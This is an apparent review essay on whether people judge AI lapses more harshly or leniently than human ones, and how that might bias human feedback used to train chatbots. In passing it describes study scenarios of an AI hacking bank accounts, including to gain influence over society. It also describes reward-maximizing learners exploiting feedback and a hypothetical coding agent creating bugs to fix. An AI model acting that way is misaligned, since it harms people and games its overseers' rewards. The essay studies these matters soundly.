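For *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues ran eight studies of gender discrimination in hiring, with over 3,900 participants in Canada, Norway and the US, according to the blog post *We're More Comfortable With Discrimination When It Is Done By Algorithms*. They found that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did, and less likely to hold the company legally liable. The company also got less credit when an algorithm reduced gender inequality than when its employees did.

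Bigman and colleagues explain the weaker outrage by people's doubt that a machine can be motivated by prejudice. This fits well with their result that people were more outraged by a discriminatory hiring algorithm if its programmers were men at a company known for sexist practices. However, *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) found in four studies with 1,252 people that participants saw an algorithm as more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. The finding of weaker outrage rests on a larger sample, but its explanation is less secure.

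People also judged AIs more mildly than humans in stories taken from real life. Wilson, Stefanik and Shank (2022), in *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans*, collected wrongs by AIs that people reported having encountered, then wrote nearly identical versions in which a human did the wrong. Participants judged the humans' behavior as more wrong, more intentional and more blameworthy. A second study found the same result, and showing participants the contrasting version made no significant difference. This suggests that people who notice the double standard are willing to stand by it. In their comments, participants often described the AIs as merely programmed. They considered the humans either fully responsible or innocent because they had made a mistake.

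People's judgments of machines and humans differ much more on blame than on wrongness. Maninger and Shank (2022), in *Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations*, gave 281 people matched stories about humans or machines. In one, a weight-loss kiosk or its human worker tells a woman how fat she looks in her jeans. In another, a robot or human referee makes bad calls to help a favored team. On 5-point scales, the average wrongness rating was 3.41 for machines and 3.56 for humans. The average blame rating was 2.34 for machines and 3.88 for humans, a gap about ten times as large.

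Participants saw the act as intentional in 82 percent of ratings of humans and 44 percent of ratings of machines. They also thought the machines were much less able to change the outcome. Each participant rated six stories in random order. The order matters because one AI's lapse can affect how people view other AIs, as Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis argue in *The AI Double Standard* (2024).

When Maninger and Shank adjusted for perceived ability, intention, reasons, responsibility and wrongness, only a small gap in blame remained. For unfair acts the gap reversed, and people blamed the machine slightly more. People might therefore blame an unfair AI more than an unfair person if they saw both as equally capable and deliberate. An experiment that varied how capable the machine seemed would be stronger evidence than this statistical adjustment.

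A person who rates a chatbot's answer is judging something the chatbot did, which is closer to judging wrongness than to assigning blame. The small difference in wrongness judgments may therefore be more relevant to ratings than the large difference in blame. This is a conjecture, because none of these experiments included ratings for training.

### Little or no difference

Stuart and Kneer also found that people judged the same act as equally wrong whether a human or a machine did it, but blamed the machine somewhat less. Their 513 participants in the US read about Jarvis, who manages a company's potato fields and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that could make its own decisions. Jarvis knew about the pollution in some versions but not in others. Either a dry season left many people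 seriously ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertilizer and nobody suffered.

Ratings of wrongness did not differ significantly by whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot. People blamed the robot less than the human or the company in three of the four combinations of knowledge and outcome. But the kind of agent explained only about 4 percent of the variation in blame that the other factors left unexplained, compared with about 22 percent for whether Jarvis knew about the pollution.

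In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) studied cases in which a human and a machine both act on their own and contribute to the same harm. Their three studies, with 628 participants in total, used stories about automated driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed whoever had violated a norm more than whoever had followed it. In the first two studies this difference was not significantly larger for humans than for machines, though that doesn't prove people treat the two identically. The stories made it clear who had broken a norm, so participants had less reason to rely on assumptions about what humans and machines intend.

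### Accident or intention?

Assumptions about intention could explain why people are harsher on machines for accidents and milder on them for discrimination. In Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, Hidalgo describes a statistical model that predicts how wrong people consider an act from how much harm and intention they see in it. In simplified form, with $W$ for wrongness, $H$ for harm and $I$ for intention, the model is roughly

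$$W_{\text{human}} \approx a + b\,(H \times I), \qquad W_{\text{machine}} \approx c + d\,H.$$

For a human, harm counts for little without intention. For a machine, intention hardly matters.

Suppose harm and intention run from 0 to 10 and, for illustration only, $a$ and $c$ are 0, $b$ is 0.1 and $d$ is 0.5. An accident with harm 8 and intention 1 scores 0.8 for a human and 4 for a machine. If the same harm looks deliberate, with intention 9, the human scores 7.2 and the machine still scores 4. Under the same two formulas, the machine looks worse than the human after an accident but better after a deliberate wrong.

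Hidalgo and colleagues add that people tend to see either a lot of intention or very little in what a human does, and a moderate amount in what a machine does. Similarly, people in the study by Wilson and colleagues described humans in their comments as either fully responsible or merely mistaken.

The model describes an average tendency, and the fertilizer experiment doesn't fit it. Participants judged the robot's act more wrong if it knew about the pollution, much as they did with the human. They also blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when rain prevented any harm, the opposite of what we would expect if outcomes governed how people judge machines. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once somebody had been hurt, participants sensed a risk that blaming the robot would excuse the responsible humans. The drop in blame was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the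 pollution and not significant when it didn't, so the result needs repeating.

### Does a humanlike AI get more blame?

If people excuse machines because they see little mind in them, a more humanlike machine should get more blame. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, similarly start from the idea that people will treat humanlike robots more like humans. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested this effect on blame in three studies.

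In Joo's first study, 180 people read about lapses modeled on real incidents, such as an AI showing violent videos to children. They then divided the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. Each additional point on a 7-point scale of how much mind they saw in the AI went with about 4 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and about 3 points less for the company. This is a correlation, and people who already blamed the AI may have been more inclined to see a mind in it.

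The second study varied the description of the AI. Some of the 163 participants read about a nameless program that prioritized high-status people for COVID-19 vaccines, or one that censored important news. Others read that the AI was called Tay, a tall 30-year-old who liked hiking and whose favorite movie was *Star Wars*. These details raised blame for the AI by about 0.7 points on a 7-point scale but did not significantly change blame for the programmer, company or government.

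Participants in the second study rated each party separately. In the third, 101 people again divided 100 percent between the parties, and the humanlike AI got a larger share while the company got a smaller one. Both differences were small, about a third of a standard deviation, and were statistically significant only in a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference in just the predicted direction.

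Part of the apparent drop in the company's blame comes from how blame is measured. People who have to divide 100 percent of the blame can't give the AI 10 more points without taking 10 from someone else, whereas people who rate each party on a separate scale can blame everyone more. A smaller share for the company therefore doesn't show that people excuse it, nor does a larger share for the AI show that they judge it more harshly than a human. In Joo's studies, participants consistently blamed the AI less than the human parties, even when it had a name and hobbies.

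### An AI and its user

Many of these experiments used robots or simple decision programs. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) instead asked about an AI that chooses how to carry out a task. In their first study, 50 people from the UK and the US read about a user who tells an AI to generate money, which the AI does by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated blame for the AI and the user on separate scales from 0 to 100, and the averages were 78.4 for the AI and 45 for the user.

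People may have blamed the AI more than the user because the AI broke into bank accounts, while the user gave only an innocent instruction to earn some money. A human thief would presumably also get more blame than the person who gave him that instruction. To find out whether people judge the AI too harshly, we need to know how much they would blame a human who hacked the accounts after the same request.

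Carro and Lagnado's later studies allow this comparison. In one, the AI acted on a human's instructions, and in another, they swapped the roles. The table shows the average blame.

| Role | AI in this role | Human in this role |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hacks accounts after a request to make money | 74 | 94 |
| Hacks accounts after an instruction to hack them | 47 | 87 |
| Tells the other to hack accounts | 57 | 87 |
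| Asks the other only to make money | 26 | 50 |

The human got 20 to 40 points more blame than the AI in every role. This suggests that people blame an AI less than a human who does the same thing, even though an AI got far more blame than its user in the same research.

The comparison has weaknesses. Carro and Lagnado recruited people for the original and swapped versions in separate studies, and those who read the swapped versions were about seven years older on average. The swap also changed the wrongdoer's partner, so the human hacker was following an AI, and participants may have thought that a person should find it easy to ignore a machine's instructions. A better test would keep the instructor human and change only who does the hacking.

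Blame for the AI also depended on who chose the crime. Participants gave a blame score of 47 to an AI that hacked accounts on a user's orders and 74 to one that came up with the idea itself. An AI with even more freedom, which decided by itself to seek influence over society and hacked banks to pay for it, scored 73, so the ambition of the AI's reasons doesn't seem to matter.

Rating each party on a separate scale reduces the problem of shared blame but doesn't remove it. People still shifted blame when the story included more parties, even though their scores didn't have to add up to a fixed total. When Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, blame for a user who had asked only for money fell from 50 to 28. Adding a careless developer also lowered judgments of the user but hardly changed those of the AI.

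### When the AI cannot be at fault

People blamed the AI much less in a legal setting. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 people in the US act as jurors in cases of unintended harm involving generative AI. Each juror judged two of four cases, which concerned a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and the loss of business data. After some training in what counts as legal fault, the jurors divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI.

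About 36 percent of the mock jurors gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case, and the AI got some fault in 25 percent of all verdicts. These figures aren't directly comparable with the score of 78.4 that Carro and Lagnado found, because their AI had chosen to commit a crime. The mock jurors were judging unintended harm, and they could give the AI fault only by taking it from the victim, the company or the user.

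Jurors blamed the AI more often when its company had also contributed to the harm. They assigned the AI some fault in 40 percent of verdicts on the leaked manuscript and 37 percent on the data loss, and the company had played a part in both. The company had played no part in the fake kidnapping or the weight-loss plan, where the figures were 16 percent and 10 percent. The cases differed in other ways too, but these results give little support to the idea that people blame an AI mainly when there is no company to blame.

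Seeing a mind in AI also made little difference. Jurors who saw more agency or experience in the AI systems they used every day assigned only slightly more fault to the AI, with correlations of about 0.1. Joo found a stronger link, but asked participants about the mind of the AI in the story. A person may see their own chatbot as a tool and still think the AI in a story has a mind.

Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the blame again. In the manuscript case, three jurors had first assigned 10 percent of the blame to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. One of them moved the AI's entire share to the company, raising it to 55 percent. Another lowered the company's share to 30 percent and raised the victim's to 25 and the user's to 45.

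In 73 percent of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, some of its share of the blame shifted to the victim or the user. Much of this shift could come from jurors scaling up the other three shares to total 100. But in 27 percent of the verdicts, the victim or user took on more blame than this scaling would produce, so blame depends partly on which targets are available. Feedback buttons have the opposite limitation, because a user who is angry with the company can rate only the AI's answer, and some of that anger may affect the rating.

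In the mock trials, some people blamed the AI even when asked about legal fault. But the trials included no version in which a human employee deleted the data or leaked the manuscript, so they don't show whether people blame an AI more than they would blame a person.

### Which lapses get a harsher judgment?

The evidence that people judge an AI more harshly than a human who does the same thing is strongest for physical accidents that a human could hardly have avoided. The failed tsunami gamble also suggests harsher judgment of AI, but it is a single story, and the evidence from trolley problems is mixed. For discrimination, insults and deliberate crime, most of the evidence suggests that people judge AI more leniently, especially when assigning blame. Anyone who assumes that raters are too hard on every kind of AI lapse, and adjusts the ratings upward to compensate, could make this leniency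 worse.

It is harder to predict how people will judge an AI that gives harmful advice. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose of medicine has usually made a mistake, and someone may get hurt, so people might judge it as they judge a driverless car. But Carro and Lagnado cite a 2025 study by Qiao and colleagues in which people judged humans and AI about equally in healthcare. An experimenter could test this by attributing the same dangerous advice to either a chatbot or a human adviser and varying whether anyone followed it.

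## What are people trying to achieve when they penalize an AI?

People can judge an AI's lapse equally harshly but want the penalty to achieve different things. Suppose a chatbot invents a source for a student's essay, and the student gives the answer the lowest score. The student might want *retribution*, which means imposing a loss on the chatbot because they think it deserves one. Another possible aim is *deterrence*, which means making a wrongdoer expect to lose by doing the same thing again. The student might also be *teaching* the model to give better answers by marking this one as wrong. Or the score could be a *message to the maker*, meant for someone at the company.

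Deterrence and teaching are easy to confuse because both aim to change future behavior. A penalty meant to teach only has to make clear which answer was wrong, but one meant to deter has to be large enough to outweigh the expected gain from wrongdoing. If people catch only one invented source in ten, the penalty must be more than ten times the gain from inventing one. A student who wants to deter an AI should therefore be harshest on the lapses that are hardest to spot. Deterrence can also work on onlookers, but a private score can't deter other companies because they never see it.

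The four aims should lead to different scores when the model improves, or when it is about to go out of use.

| Aim | The model partly improves | The lapse has stopped | The model retires tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retribution | Low score for any wrong that remains | Low scores may continue, as payment for the past | Low score |
| Deterrence | Low score for any lapse that remains | No penalty unless the lapse returns | No reason to penalize |
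| Teaching | Praise for the improvement | No penalty | No reason to penalize |
| Message to the maker | Low score until the company responds | Low scores may continue until the company responds | Low score if the company will read it |

These are predictions, and no known study has sorted real ratings this way. One person may also have several aims at once.

### Punishment that people expect to fail

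*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021) compared the punishment people want for machines with what they expect it to achieve. In the study, 3,315 US residents read a story about a harmful act in medicine or war, committed by an AI program, a robot or a human that was either fully autonomous or supervised by a human. They rated how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved on a four-point scale, apparently from 0 to 3.

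The average was 1.42 for machines and 2.41 for humans. The gap in responsibility ratings was similar, at 1.48 for machines and 2.34 for humans. Participants wanted somewhat more punishment for autonomous wrongdoers than for supervised ones, and about as much for an AI program as for a robot.

Participants were split over punishing machines, which the average doesn't show. Their answers leaned toward the two ends of the scale, with a standard deviation of 1.28, compared with about 1.12 if all four answers had been equally popular. A considerable number wanted no punishment at all. Participants agreed much more about humans, with a standard deviation of 0.82.

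People who were going to judge a machine first answered questions about what punishing one would achieve, using a five-point scale centered on 0. A negative average means that they mostly disagreed.

| Belief | Average answer | Correlation with punishment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Punishing the machine would achieve retribution | -0.89 | 0.28 |
| Punishing it would deter future offenses | -0.75 | 0.34 |
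| The machine could learn from its wrongdoing | 0.55 | -0.02 |

Many participants asked for punishment just after saying it would fail, even though they had a reason to ask for less of it, if only to look consistent. Results were similar in a second, demographically representative sample of 244 people.

The near-zero correlation suggests that people don't punish machines mainly to teach them, since those who believed that machines can learn should then have punished more. However, participants may have thought that engineers could correct a machine without punishing it. Lima and colleagues note that reprogramming could prevent future offenses, and that it is unclear how people picture a machine's reform. The other two correlations are modest, and even the belief in deterrence accounts for only about 12 percent of the variation in punishment.

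People may have had aims that the questions left out. Lima and colleagues suggest that punishing an AI could show other humans that an act is wrong. Participants also held the people and companies behind the machine responsible and wanted to punish them, which would be consistent with punishing the machine to send its maker a message. It is still an open question whether punishing the manufacturer would reduce the wish to punish the machine.

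People who want to punish an AI don't seem to need it to suffer. In two online studies in *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots* (Lee, Ruijten and colleagues, 2021), participants watched videos of a robot that admitted to letting four people die in a trolley problem. They were more willing to punish the robot than to blame it. The less capacity for emotion they saw in it, the more willing they were to punish it, which is odd if they wanted it to suffer. In a third study, people met a robot in a laboratory and wanted neither to blame nor to punish it. Chatbot users give their ratings through a screen, so the online results may be more relevant to them, but the difference between the studies could also come from who took part.

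### No one who deserves it

People's own accounts of why they punish may be unreliable. *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (Danaher, 2016) cites research by Carlsmith and Darley in which people said they favored deterrence but punished as retribution would require. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) describes an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra that suggests the same may be true when people punish machines. After a computer program unfairly split a shared fund, participants gave up some of their own reward so that the program would get less. They acknowledged afterwards that money means nothing to a computer.

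Danaher's argument begins with this appetite for retribution, which leads people who suffer harm to look for a culprit who deserves to suffer in return. As robots take on more work, they will cause more harm, so people will want to punish the robots or their makers. But a robot probably lacks the intentions and moral understanding that make someone culpable. Its makers may not have intended the harm or recklessly risked it, especially if the robot learned the behavior by itself. In a large team, each person also carries only a small share of the blame. Danaher calls this a *retribution gap*, in which people want to punish someone but no one deserves it.

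Compensation doesn't close this gap. An insurance fund can pay a victim's hospital bill even if nobody was at fault, but that still leaves no guilty party to punish.

One proposed remedy is to hold a company's senior managers responsible for its robots, as armies hold commanders responsible for their troops. Danaher accepts that this might work but warns that it can punish people who don't deserve it. His example is Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese commander whom the victors of the Second World War executed for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although he was allegedly unaware of them. Alternatively, people might come to see robots as humanlike and be content to punish them directly. Danaher points out that companies would then have a reason to design robots that draw blame away from the company.

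Kraaijeveld (2020), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, replies that people's retributive intuitions can't by themselves justify retribution. Likewise, a rater's anger isn't evidence that the model deserves a lower score.

Danaher is concerned with who deserves punishment. Ungless and colleagues describe a different problem, a "satisfaction gap", in which victims and the watching public might stay unsatisfied even after a court had punished a developer who was at fault. They draw on Mulligan's *Revenge against Robots* (2018), which argues that victims can't simply choose to get satisfaction from the punishment of someone other than the apparent cause of their suffering.

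Mulligan imagines a pedestrian who is hit by a car and gets generous compensation from a charity, while the driver walks away and never thinks about the accident again. The pedestrian has lost no money but may still feel frustrated. Mulligan argues that the purpose of revenge is to restore the standing between victim and wrongdoer, and that an apology or a public judgment can sometimes do this without hurting anyone. Eng and Yam sometimes found that people felt less satisfied that justice had been done after punishing machines, which suggests that the gap is real, but Ungless and colleagues say that its size is unknown.

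They also suggest giving users a structured way to express displeasure with an AI, which might make conversations go better and improve the training data. A feedback button already does some of this, but a user who presses it to feel better will stop when the anger passes, whether or not the model has received a useful correction by then.

### The same step, praised and scolded

People who are trying to teach don't rate each act on its own merits either. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After each step, participants moved a slider to give feedback ranging from a mild electric shock to treats, which the experimenters coded from -50 to 50.

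Participants heard that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by taking a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. Each participant trained one kind of dog for two rounds, and in the third round every dog took the detour.

Participants gave the first step of that detour an average rating of 9.8 if the dog had been bad, -18.3 if it had been alright and -10.8 if it had been good. On average, they praised the same step in a dog that had been doing worse and criticized it in the others.

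MacGlashan and colleagues propose that this kind of feedback measures how much better or worse an action is than the learner's usual behavior. The mathematical name for this quantity is the *advantage*:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s).$$

Here $\pi$ is the learner's current way of behaving. $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the total reward it can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then behaves as usual, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the total it can expect if it behaves as usual from $s$ onward. Suppose crossing the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest route 10. The detour then has an advantage of 6 for a dog that always crosses the green squares, 0 for a dog that always takes the detour, and -4 for a dog that always takes the shortest route.

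This explains why participants praised the bad dog and criticized the good one. It doesn't explain the -18.3 for the alright dog, which did no worse than usual and should have got about 0. Participants may have lost patience with the dog because it kept taking the same detour after two rounds of feedback. The experimenters had scripted its route, so feedback couldn't change it. A chatbot could provoke the same impatience if it repeats a mistake after a thumbs-down, which can happen because developers usually retrain a model on ratings only later, if at all.

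An algorithm makes mistakes if it treats such feedback as a fixed score for the action. In the illustration, it would receive a 6 from one trainer and a -4 from another, average them to 1, and rate the detour as barely worth taking. Yet both trainers ranked the three routes in the same order, and their ratings differed only because their dogs had behaved differently before.

MacGlashan and colleagues produced a similar failure with a real robot and TAMER, an earlier algorithm that learns a fixed score for each action. A trainer taught the robot to stay still when it saw a pink ball, using many quick rewards that added up to a high score, and then to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it a single reward. The robot then moved forward, because TAMER had treated the one small reward as a sign that staying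 was worth less and had lowered the score for staying below the score for moving.

Their own algorithm, COACH, avoids this mistake because it makes an action more likely after any positive feedback. But in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can still settle on behavior that isn't the best. They proved that a modified version converges whether trainers rate an action's immediate reward, its correctness or its improvement on recent behavior. The proof assumes consistent feedback, which an angry user may not give.

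These findings only partly apply to chatbots. A rater who compares two answers to the same prompt can judge each against the other, so the model's past behavior should matter less. But a user who presses thumbs-down in the middle of a long conversation has already seen how the model behaved earlier. If the stored record leaves out those earlier turns, the reward model can't separate a judgment of the answer from a judgment of the whole conversation.

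### Rewards as messages

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) examines what trainers expect a learner to do with a reward. They might expect it to try to collect as much reward as possible (the *reinforcement* view), or to treat the reward as a sign that it did what the trainer wanted (the *communication* view).

The two views predict different behavior when a task has several steps. Suppose an owner wants a dog to follow a path into the house and gives it a biscuit for each step in the right direction. A dog that treats the biscuits as signs will learn the route, but one that only wants biscuits will walk back down the path and up again, because the biscuits stop once it enters the house.

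Ho and colleagues had 39 people rate single steps by a series of virtual dogs, and 36 of them gave ratings that contained at least one loop of this kind. When a loop mixed scolding with praise, the experimenters counted it only if the participant had said that a dog would prefer the mixture to nothing, so people weren't simply misjudging how much a scolding hurts. The result was nearly the same when the scale offered only physical feedback, such as shocks and biscuits, and when it offered only words.

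In a later experiment, 180 people trained algorithms that responded to their feedback. Participants could teach the whole task to algorithms that interpreted feedback as signs. Algorithms that maximized reward learned to stay on the path but not to finish the task, because they exploited the rewards along the way. Participants didn't reduce those rewards to correct this behavior.

Standard training on human ratings combines both views, because the reward model treats ratings as signs and the policy then learns to collect high scores. A chatbot giving a single answer can't repeat steps to collect more reward, and Ho and colleagues note that the two views make the same predictions for one-step tasks. The problem is more relevant to an AI agent that works in many steps. If users reward a coding agent each time it fixes a bug, an agent trained to collect those rewards could gain by creating bugs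 to fix.

The dogs broke a rule about where to walk, which is hardly immoral, so these experiments show how people teach rather than how they treat a wrongdoer. The participants also used the scale differently from one another. In the first experiment, one group of 15 rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another group of 16 rewarded any step onto a permitted square, even in the wrong direction. Raters of AI answers might differ in the same way. Some might give a high score to any acceptable answer and others only to the best one, so a strict rater would look punitive without being angry.

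### Is a harsh rating good teaching?

Someone who gives harsh ratings might reply that motives don't matter, because training on a low score changes the model, and so teaches it, whatever the rater felt.

This is right in some cases. A rater who wants retribution and a rater who wants to teach the AI would both give a low score after a new lapse, so the rater's anger may make no difference to the data.

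Wanting to teach an AI and wanting retribution lead to different scores for its next answer. Suppose a student complains that a chatbot invented a source, and the chatbot admits the mistake and supplies a real one. A student who wants to teach the chatbot would rate this correction highly, but one who wants retribution might give it a thumbs-down to punish the first answer again. The system would record that rating as a judgment of the correction, and training on enough such records would discourage the model from admitting mistakes. This follows from how pointwise feedback works, but how often users rate corrections this way is unknown.

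Teaching also probably doesn't require severity. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment that communicates disapproval to work as well as a harmful one. A rater who only wants to teach therefore has little reason to go below the score that marks an answer as wrong. Lower scores are informative only if the rater saves them for worse failures. If a rater gives 1 out of 7 to both a false police tip and a misremembered date, the scores don't show which was worse.

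A written comment might help distinguish the aims. Mutaf and Molnar (2026), in *Punishing to Communicate or Retaliate*, gave 213 Americans and 207 Turks four scenarios about personal punishment. People with strong motives to communicate preferred to send a message with the punishment, while people who valued honor highly were less motivated to communicate and more motivated to retaliate. A user who explains what was wrong with an answer may therefore be more likely to want it fixed, though the study wasn't about punishing AI.

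The defense of harsh ratings also assumes that raters will notice when a penalty teaches the wrong lesson. Participants in Ho and colleagues' experiment watched their learner respond after every step and still kept giving it rewards that it exploited. People who rate AI answers for training rarely see the model their ratings help produce, so they have even less chance to correct themselves.

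## Do raters and users punish AI in the feedback they give?

Human feedback on language models comes mainly from paid raters, who compare or score answers, and from users, who react to answers they asked for themselves. Either can mark a model down after a lapse, but a rater is usually an outsider to the lapse while a user is often its victim, so the results of the punishment games apply to them differently.

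### The rater as a paid bystander

A paid rater is in much the same position as Carol, the observer who could pay to fine Ann in the third-party punishment game, because something like a false police tip doesn't harm the rater. But unlike Carol, a rater gives up little or nothing by giving a harsh label, so people's judgments of written stories probably predict raters' labels better than fines like Carol's do. If so, raters will tend to be harder on an AI than on a human when an accident hurts someone, and about as hard or slightly easier on the AI when the lapse is discrimination.

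Raters also aren't competing with the model for money, so they can't be giving it low scores to catch up, which is one of Carol's motives.

Carol might also fine Ann to look good, since people think better of third parties who punish. A rater's audience is the company that checks the labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes checking how much raters agree with one another as standard quality control. Under that check, the safest label is the one that colleagues will give. A rater who finds a lapse trivial might mark it down heavily because others probably will, and an angry rater has a reason to mark less harshly than they want to.

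The biggest difference between raters and Carol is that raters have instructions. Carol decides for herself what Ann deserves, but a rater who follows the guidelines isn't punishing anyone, even if the label is severe. To find punitive bias, a researcher would have to look at deductions that go beyond the guidelines and at how raters score lapses the guidelines don't mention.

An experiment could do this by giving trained raters the same guidelines and a mix of answers, some with a moral lapse and others with an ordinary error that carries the same deduction under the guidelines. Half the raters would believe that a person wrote the answers, and half that an AI did. If raters deducted more than the guidelines allow for the lapses but not for the errors, they would show punitive bias by the instruction standard. If they deducted more from the supposed AI than from the supposed person, they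 would show it by the human-parity standard. Without such results, the claim that paid raters punish AI rests on analogy with the games.

Research on other kinds of labeling gives some indirect evidence. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite Sap and colleagues, who found that people's beliefs and identities influenced which texts they labeled as toxic. They also cite Sharma and colleagues, who found in existing preference data that people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Labels therefore reflect more than the quality of an answer. But neither finding concerns how harshly people rate a lapse, and the second suggests that they could rate some lapses too leniently, such as flattering a user who is wrong.

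### Could stress change what raters prefer?

Much of the research on raters looks for stable differences between people. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that the same rater may also judge differently from one day to the next. A worker who labels violent material in the morning might still feel the strain when comparing chatbot answers that afternoon. The comparisons could also cause strain themselves when the prompts concern abuse or self-harm. Public reports document psychological strain among content moderators and safety labelers, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say it is unclear whether raters who compare answers have worked under similar conditions.

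They work out what strain would do to the labels. Let $p_0$ be the probability that an unstrained rater prefers answer $y$, $\delta$ the change in that probability under strain, and $f$ the share of labels that come from strained raters. The share of all labels that favor $y$ is then

$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta.$$

If one in five labels comes from a strained rater, and strain raises the probability of choosing one of two options by 15 points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Hiring more raters under the same conditions doesn't remove this 3-point shift, because strain changes the average.

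Raters who share a workplace may also make the same errors. If raters work in groups of $n$ and their judgments have a correlation of $\rho$ within each group, the effective number of independent raters is the actual number divided by $1+(n-1)\rho$. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation makes the shift harder to measure, but no larger. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured the correlation among raters who train chatbots.

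The same calculation applies to anger. If one label in ten came from an angry rater, and anger lowered the chance of choosing an answer with a lapse by 30 percentage points, that answer's share of votes would fall by 3 percentage points. Whether this matters depends on how much it changes the reward model and the policy.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, however, expect strained raters to favor answers that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them unconditionally and delay advice. They do not predict harsher marking. They make five predictions that contrast this account with a simpler one, in which training makes models warmer on every topic.

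| Prediction | What the simpler account predicts |
|---|---|
| 1. The longer raters have worked with distressing content, the more they prefer unconditional validation | Preferences stay stable over time |
| 2. The validating style is strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on factual questions | Warmth rises equally on all topics |
| 3. Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on prompts related to trauma and least on neutral ones | None given |
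| 4. On prompts about distress, affected models validate far more than they redirect the user toward solutions or help | Validation and redirection are balanced |
| 5. On borderline safety prompts, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, affected models offer support more often than stock refusals | Refusals are more common and more formulaic |

Only the first prediction is about raters, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. Outsiders can look for evidence of the others in a model's answers, and the paper proposes an audit to do this. The auditor assembles 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. Each model answers every prompt at least five times with fixed background instructions, and the auditor repeats the run without them. Software then measures features such as the number of validating phrases, how early the first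 one appears and how often the model refuses. The auditor also compares the answers about trauma and loneliness with people's replies on peer-support forums. The auditor checks the measurements on a fifth of the answers and then compares the models on each type of prompt.

The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data. Its proposed pilot study of three successive training stages of Tulu 3, an openly available model, would test the measuring method rather than the effect of stress. Even a clear result from the full audit would not show that strain caused the pattern, because a developer may have trained for emotional warmth on purpose.

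The fifth prediction is that a strained rater would be more willing to reward, rather than punish, a comforting answer when a cautious guideline might call for a refusal. But the paper also draws on research suggesting that people use their own mood as a clue to the quality of what they are judging, so an irritated rater might take the irritation as a sign that an answer is bad and mark it harshly. On a scale from 1 to 7, this would lower the scores of good and bad answers alike. In a comparison of two answers, much of the effect would cancel out, unless the rater directed the irritation at a lapse in one of them.

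Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest controlled studies that compare raters under neutral and stressful conditions. Including answers with moral lapses in such a study would show whether stress makes raters rate those answers more harshly or more leniently.

### Victims, onlookers and accomplices

Users seem more like the responder in the ultimatum game, who personally receives the insulting offer. A student who hands in an essay with an invented source has a grievance against the chatbot that invented it. But many lapses hurt someone other than the user. If a manager uses a chatbot to screen job applications and it discriminates, only the manager, not the rejected applicants, can give feedback. Some users also ask for the lapse. Someone who wants a convincing scam email may reward the model for an answer that an uninvolved observer would want to punish.

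The findings on second-party punishment therefore apply only to users whom the lapse has hurt. Even these users can tell the chatbot to fix its answer, an option that most games leave out. In Heffner and FeldmanHall's experiment, far fewer people chose to punish when they could get full compensation instead. If chatbot users behave similarly, most of their negative feedback will be requests to fix the answer.

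Real conversations broadly fit this. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, examined two collections of chat logs. LMSYS came from a website where people compare models, and WildChat came from a service that gave people free access to GPT models in exchange for their logs. In just over 100 conversations, the researchers labeled every user message after the first by whether it contained feedback on the previous answer.

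Feedback appeared in 43 of 74 second messages in LMSYS and 30 of 34 in WildChat. From the fifth message onward, it appeared in 109 of 111 messages across both collections. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare. But Liu and colleagues count a message as negative if the user rephrases the request, asks for missing information, or points out an error. Few people would call it punishment when a user asks for a label on the vertical axis of a graph, but that request counts as negative feedback because it implies that the first graph wasn't good enough.

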